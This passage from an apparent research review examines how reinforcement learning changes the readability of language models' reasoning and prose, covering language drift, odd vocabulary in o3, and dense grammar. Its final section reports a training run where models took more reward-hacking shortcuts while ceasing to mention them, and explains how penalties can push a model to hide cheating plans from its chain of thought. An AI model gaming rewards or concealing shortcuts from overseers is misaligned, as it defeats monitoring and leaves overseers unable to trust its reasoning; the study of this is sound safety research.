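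But some of the odd reasoning in these examples may be poor arithmetic rather than drift, since small models make mistakes under any kind of training. One of the supervised Gemma model's solutions, for example, contains the line "10 - 15 = 5".

Sullivan and Koller also did not score the models' reasoning before training, so the comparison has no baseline. The supervised models had learned from solutions that set out each calculation clearly, so their reasoning may have become easier to follow than it was originally. Llama's score of −0.24 could reflect an improvement under supervised training, a decline under RLVR or both. The readers' guesses also depend on where a solution puts its calculations. A solution that multiplies the important numbers in its first line reveals more early than one that begins by restating the question, even if a person would find both equally clear.

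With five seeds per model, the results are not accidents of a single run, but they still come from only three models and one dataset. The task's novelty to Qwen is not the only difference between it and the other two models, Llama and Gemma. Qwen is also larger, comes from another company and ended up much more accurate, and any of these differences could explain its different result just as well.

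Cross-lingual collapse supports part of Sullivan and Koller's explanation and challenges another part. Harder problems did bring more drift, as they would predict. But they also expect little drift when training draws out an ability the model already has. Training did this with the Llama model that abandoned Ukrainian, which could already reason in English, yet its language changed almost completely. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether language mixing counts as drift in their sense, but by their own definition it seems to, since people rarely answer a Ukrainian question in English.

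The scores for separately trained copies come from replacing the chat models with the other four runs of the same model and method. Sullivan and Koller conclude from the negative scores for Llama and Gemma that each run drifted in its own direction. That is plausible, but supervised copies all imitate the same solutions, which would give them a common style even if the RLVR copies had hardly drifted. The other copies would also struggle with the reasoning if RLVR made it less clear to everyone. For Qwen, the RLVR copies understood each other better than the supervised copies did.

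None of the 30 runs included a KL penalty or a language reward, so the experiment can't show whether either would have kept Llama and Gemma readable, or how much it would have reduced accuracy.

### Forty tasks and a reward for sufficient reasoning

Results are more mixed across a larger set of tasks. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. They deleted the final answer from each chain of thought and gave the rest to a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as *sufficient* if GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times. The share of sufficient reasoning fell during training in 17 of the 40 tasks.

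They also measured whether the trained model used its own reasoning. If p_k is the probability it gives to its final answer after reading the first k of the T tokens in its chain of thought, the *causal importance* of the reasoning is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. A JS score near zero means that the model was about as sure of its answer at the start as at the end. The score fell in 19 tasks, and in 18 it ended below 0.1. Where both measures ended very low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well or better. Sullivan and Koller checked for the same problem and found that their models generally used their chains of thought.

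On a task that required manipulating a matrix, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that skipped the intermediate matrices. Such a plan can consist entirely of ordinary English sentences with their ordinary meanings and still not help a supervisor understand how the model got its answer. Neither a KL penalty nor a language reward is designed to detect this problem.

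Reasoning reliably improved on both measures only in tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In tasks with smaller gains, it tended to get worse. This suggests another explanation for the results of Sullivan and Koller's three models. Qwen gained 59 points and stayed readable, while Llama and Gemma gained 21 and 11 points and did not. Models may become less readable because they learn little about how to reason from the reward, not because the task is new. Neither study was designed to separate the two explanations, and a model can make a large gain just by learning to stop.

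Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. Supervised training on a small set of good solutions before RLVR raised both measures, and they kept improving during RLVR. Rewarding the two measures directly, alongside correct answers, also improved them and matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR, without any expert solutions. The language rewards, by contrast, halved the Ukrainian model's gain. A sufficiency reward trains the model to write down enough for someone else to reach the answer, while leaving it free to use its best reasoning.

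A sufficiency reward comes closer to rewarding readability itself than any other anchor tried on reasoning models so far. It resembles the frozen listener in the picture games and may have the same weakness, since a model can learn to satisfy one particular reader. Sufficiency is also a lenient standard, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Reasoning can lead GPT-4o mini to the same answer twice and still omit steps or contain false ones.

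### How much of the text changes

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by a team at Alibaba, found that RLVR substantially changes a model's next-token probabilities at only a small share of positions. The team compared trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with the original model at every position in the trained models' answers, giving both models the same preceding text. After DAPO training, which had no KL penalty, the probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions. After training with SimpleRL, a more cautious recipe, the figure was over 98%. Supervised training changed far more positions.

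Where the two models' top tokens differed, the trained model's top token usually also had a high probability under the original model. For DAPO, it was among the original model's top three tokens in more than 80% of these cases. The differences were concentrated at the beginning of an answer, which sets its approach, and to a lesser extent at the end.

These few changes accounted for the gain in accuracy. The team had the original model write answers to AIME 2024 problems but let the DAPO model choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. Changing about 280 tokens per answer, or 7.8% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%, the DAPO model's level. In the reverse experiment, the DAPO model wrote the answers, and substituting the original model's choices at about 10% of positions lowered accuracy to about 8%. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

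A model can therefore become much better at mathematics while writing mostly what the original model would have written. A reader who finds the original model's reasoning clear should usually be able to follow the trained model's too. The result also supports Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point.

Like the KL penalty, however, this measurement can miss an odd but regular style, because the original model may come to predict that style from the preceding text, as happened with the silences in the experiment of Cohen and colleagues. The two models would then agree at most positions in a text that the original model would never have begun. Agreement of 83% also leaves room for many changes. In an answer of 3,600 tokens, the other 17% is about 600 tokens, and one misplaced noun is enough to turn the price of grooming into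 "the cost of the dog".

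## What released models write

Controlled training runs show what a known reward does to a small model. The strongest models have had far more reinforcement learning, but their developers disclose little about it and usually show users only a summary of the reasoning. Outsiders therefore rely on excerpts published by companies and evaluators, open models, and the finished prose that users receive.

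### Strange words in the reasoning

The best-known examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its chains of thought. The word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times more often than in web text. Such words were more common in answers to science questions than in tests for deception, so the model probably wasn't using them to hide a plan.

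GPT-5 wrote in a similar way. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an excerpt that Sullivan and Koller reprint. It consists of fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", separated by stray quotation marks, and ends with an announcement of the final steps of some code.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, mixed foreign words into its English reasoning. Apollo found non-Latin script in 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English around them and became more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop.

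### The same model on two servers

In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose had GPT-4o grade the reasoning of several models, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero averaged 4.59, its successor R1 averaged 4.30 and the Qwen team's QwQ averaged 3.78. When Jose removed the illegible passages, performance fell considerably. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that the text was useful to the model even though people could not read it.

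The R1 result depended on which company hosted the model. R1's weights are public, so different companies can host it, and Jose had used Targon's copy. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 science questions, with three attempts at each, using Novita's copy.

| Host | Average illegibility | Attempts scoring 7 or more | Correct | Wrong |
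|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. On the questions where Targon's copy was least legible, it was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's copy. Both hosts apparently stored the weights at the same reduced precision, so nostalgebraist suspects some other fault in Targon's setup. Jose found this convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also mentioned complaints that GPT-4o gave bad scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

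The removal test also can't show that gibberish worked better than plain English would have. Deleting a passage deletes any working it contains, so a fall in accuracy shows only that the model relied on something there. Jose tried to address this by taking 100 samples for each of 100 questions, and found almost no overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although legible reasoning did better on some questions and worse on others.

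### Shorthand, idle drift or private notes

If the odd text is a useful shorthand, a developer who forbids it will lose accuracy. Besides the removal test, the main evidence that it is shorthand comes from a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, which Sullivan and Koller describe. Zhu and colleagues prompted language models to compress text until people could not read it, and models could still use the result about as well as the original. But writing "disclaim" twice in a row saves no tokens, and R1 was more accurate on the server where its gibberish disappeared.

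The wording may instead have drifted because the reward did nothing to keep it close to ordinary English. In that case, adding an anchor should do little harm to performance. Reasoning from other companies' models tends to read much more like ordinary English, even when the models are more capable than o3, so strong reasoning does not seem to require strange words. However, those companies may have trained the reasoning to be readable. Anthropic has reportedly said that it trained directly on the reasoning of its earlier Claude models, and that later models learned from that reasoning before their own reinforcement learning.

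According to a researcher involved in the study of o3's transcripts, the repetitive filler came mostly from safety training that acted directly on the reasoning text, rather than from rewards for correct answers. Before that stage, the reasoning was less repetitive, but some terms had already taken on new meanings.

The text may also be like private notes, which look strange to other people but use words consistently. The foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning fit this explanation best. If it is right, a developer may need a way to translate the text more than a penalty that keeps it close to ordinary English. A convincing way to test this would be to translate the odd passages into plain English and check whether the translation predicts what the model does next.

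These explanations can all be partly true, even of one model. A habit can also outlast its cause if a company trains each new model on the previous model's reasoning. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers give the legibility of reasoning as an example of a path-dependent factor, one that depends on a model's history, in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

### Reasoning that a weaker model can use

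*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests whether a reader can follow a model's argument, which counting odd words does not show. It uses about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Two much weaker models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, received progressively longer portions of each chain and tried to finish the problem. The main score, *transfer utility*, is the weaker models' average accuracy over all these portions, so a chain that helps early scores higher than one that becomes useful only at the end.

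| Reasoning model | Its own accuracy | Accuracy rank | Transfer utility rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most capable and most concise models are the least useful to weaker ones. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models fit this description, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. The reported correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.39, but it is only about −0.17 across the 12 overall ranks. A capable model can therefore still write reasoning that a weak one can use.

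Length matters too. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and repeated themselves. The small models may have benefited from seeing every step, though a person might find the same text exhausting. But length does not explain everything, because the correlation hardly changed when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for it. The two small models also largely agreed on which chains were helpful.

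Transfer utility gave some indication of whether weak models could check a chain of thought in mathematics or logic, but was less informative when the answer depended on facts. The comparison also omits the cases of most concern. Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models, whose developers provide only summaries of the reasoning, and used only problems that all 12 models had solved. Sullivan and Koller expect the most drift on problems that require a model to learn new behaviour.

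### Prose that is grammatical and hard to read

Users see the finished answers of closed models, so researchers can study those directly. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for constructions that psychologists have linked to slower or more difficult reading.

| Construction | Example from a model | Why it can be hard |
|---|---|---|
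| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | Nothing marks the start of the clause |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "the time objection misunderstands" | The subject clashes with what the verb leads readers to expect |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "class-time shutdown requirement" | It is unclear which nouns belong together |
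| Rare pair of words | "verified red" | The second word is hard to predict |

They also measured the distance between words that depend on each other, such as a subject and its verb, because readers have to remember the first until they reach the second. Nine recent models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, held casual conversations, fixed software bugs and wrote essays. Five smaller open models wrote essays, and three of them also held conversations. The models produced 120 conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays in total.

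All nine recent models used rare word pairs more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things. In conversation, most also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that". The human texts were film and television subtitles for conversation, posts from a question-and-answer site for coding, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students.

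The comparisons with people on inanimate subjects and rare word pairs are weaker than the others because they rest only on the school essays. The researchers did not count inanimate subjects in the subtitles or the coding posts, and they used those two collections to decide which word pairs were rare. Adults writing for a general audience might also use rarer word combinations than teenagers do.

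Clark and colleagues also compared each sentence with a paraphrase of itself, which avoids the need to find similar human texts. A translation model produced the paraphrase by turning the sentence into Japanese and back into English, which roughly preserves the meaning while replacing the wording. For almost all of the nine recent models, the originals had more rare word pairs than the paraphrases. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that" were also mostly more common in the originals, while clauses with "that" were more common in the paraphrases. The models had therefore usually used harder wording when easier wording was available.

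Translation tends to replace unusual wording in any text, which could exaggerate the effect. But it is not the whole explanation, because the older Llama models and the base version of Olmo, an open model whose developers publish several stages of its training, changed little. The gap was smaller for essays than for conversations and coding. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may encourage compression, though the essays also differ in style and subject.

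The trend can reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficulty, and the difference was clear in eight of them.

Clark and colleagues did not time anyone reading these texts or test what people understood. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) identifies this as a general shortcoming of research on machine-written prose, which lists distinctive features but seldom measures how they affect readers. Researchers have studied closely how the individual constructions make reading harder, but no one yet knows how much harder a whole answer full of them is to read.

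A penalty for bad English would do little about such prose, because every sentence can be grammatical. A KL penalty would penalize some of the rare word pairs, but almost none of the clauses without "that", because each one is ordinary English even when the model uses them too often. If the reference model already has these habits, the penalty discourages the model from dropping them.

### What a length penalty does to grammar

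Clark and colleagues suspect that the dense style comes from training that rewards correct answers while limiting length. To test this, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Both "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" counted as correct. The reward was 1 for a correct sentence minus λ for every token. Some runs also had a KL penalty with β = 0.04.

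The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts the result. If the short version saves Δ tokens, then

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})} + \frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model uses each version half the time and "that" is one token.

| Length penalty per token (λ) | Short version, best policy at β = 0.04 |
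|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 92% |

The trained models followed this general pattern, gradually shifting toward leaving out "that". Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made them omit it more than 98% of the time. People sometimes omit "that" too, but they tend to include it when the words after it are hard to predict, which helps the reader. A model that always omits it saves a token but no longer gives the reader this help.

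The habit spread to phrases such as "so (that)" and "sure (that)", which were not in the training tasks. Of four unrelated constructions that the researchers tested, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty.

In the runs with neither penalty, both versions earned the same reward, and the models ended up using the short one anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. This is a very simple form of idle drift. With a length penalty, the models used the short version consistently. Neither result comes close to "disclaim disclaim", so the experiment supports an explanation for dense prose more than one for o3's vocabulary.

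### Finding the stage responsible

Comparing released models cannot isolate a cause, because they differ in several ways at once. A company may change the original training text, the examples of reasoning, the length penalty and the human ratings between models without disclosing any of it. Even a comparison of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 shows an improvement without showing which change produced it.

In the open Olmo family, the gap between the original wording and the paraphrase grew from the base model to the chat model and again to the reasoning model. This suggests that the training after imitation of human text widened the gap, but each of those versions went through several kinds of training.

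Earlier research had linked models' overuse of particular words to training on human preferences, and *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) proposes a measure of how much of the overuse comes from that training. Clark and colleagues think preference training is a less likely source of compression, because human raters have tended to reward longer answers. A model's overused words and its dense grammar may therefore have different causes, and a single anchor may not correct both.

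### Training pressure on the reasoning

A training run at Google provides better evidence about cause, because the company could compare it with a similar run. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the description in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

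During training, terms related to shortcuts (reward hacking) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If actual shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought shortcuts were becoming less common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

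If training penalizes a model for admitting in its reasoning that it took a shortcut, the model can leave out the admission and still benefit from the shortcut. But the model can avoid a penalty that applies only to odd wording by making the same admission in plain words. DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language, for example, gives an admission in English the same score as any other English sentence.

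A KL penalty is less neutral, because a reference model assigns probabilities to content as well as style. Suppose a plan to cheat appears in one in 10,000 of the reference model's chains of thought, and in one in ten of the trained model's. Each stated plan then adds about 6.9 nats to the log-ratio. At β = 0.05, this subtracts about 0.35 points, a third of the reward for a correct answer. Cheating without stating the plan avoids this part of the penalty, so a penalty meant to preserve English could also encourage the model to leave such plans out of its chain of thought.

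Some risk remains when the penalty excludes the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model to give safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe too, even when the reward is not based on the reasoning.

Google measured how many shortcuts were acknowledged in the reasoning, so its figures are not direct evidence that a style penalty has the same effect. A developer who adds a style penalty can check for this effect as Google did, by looking for shortcuts in the solutions and counting how many are acknowledged in the reasoning.
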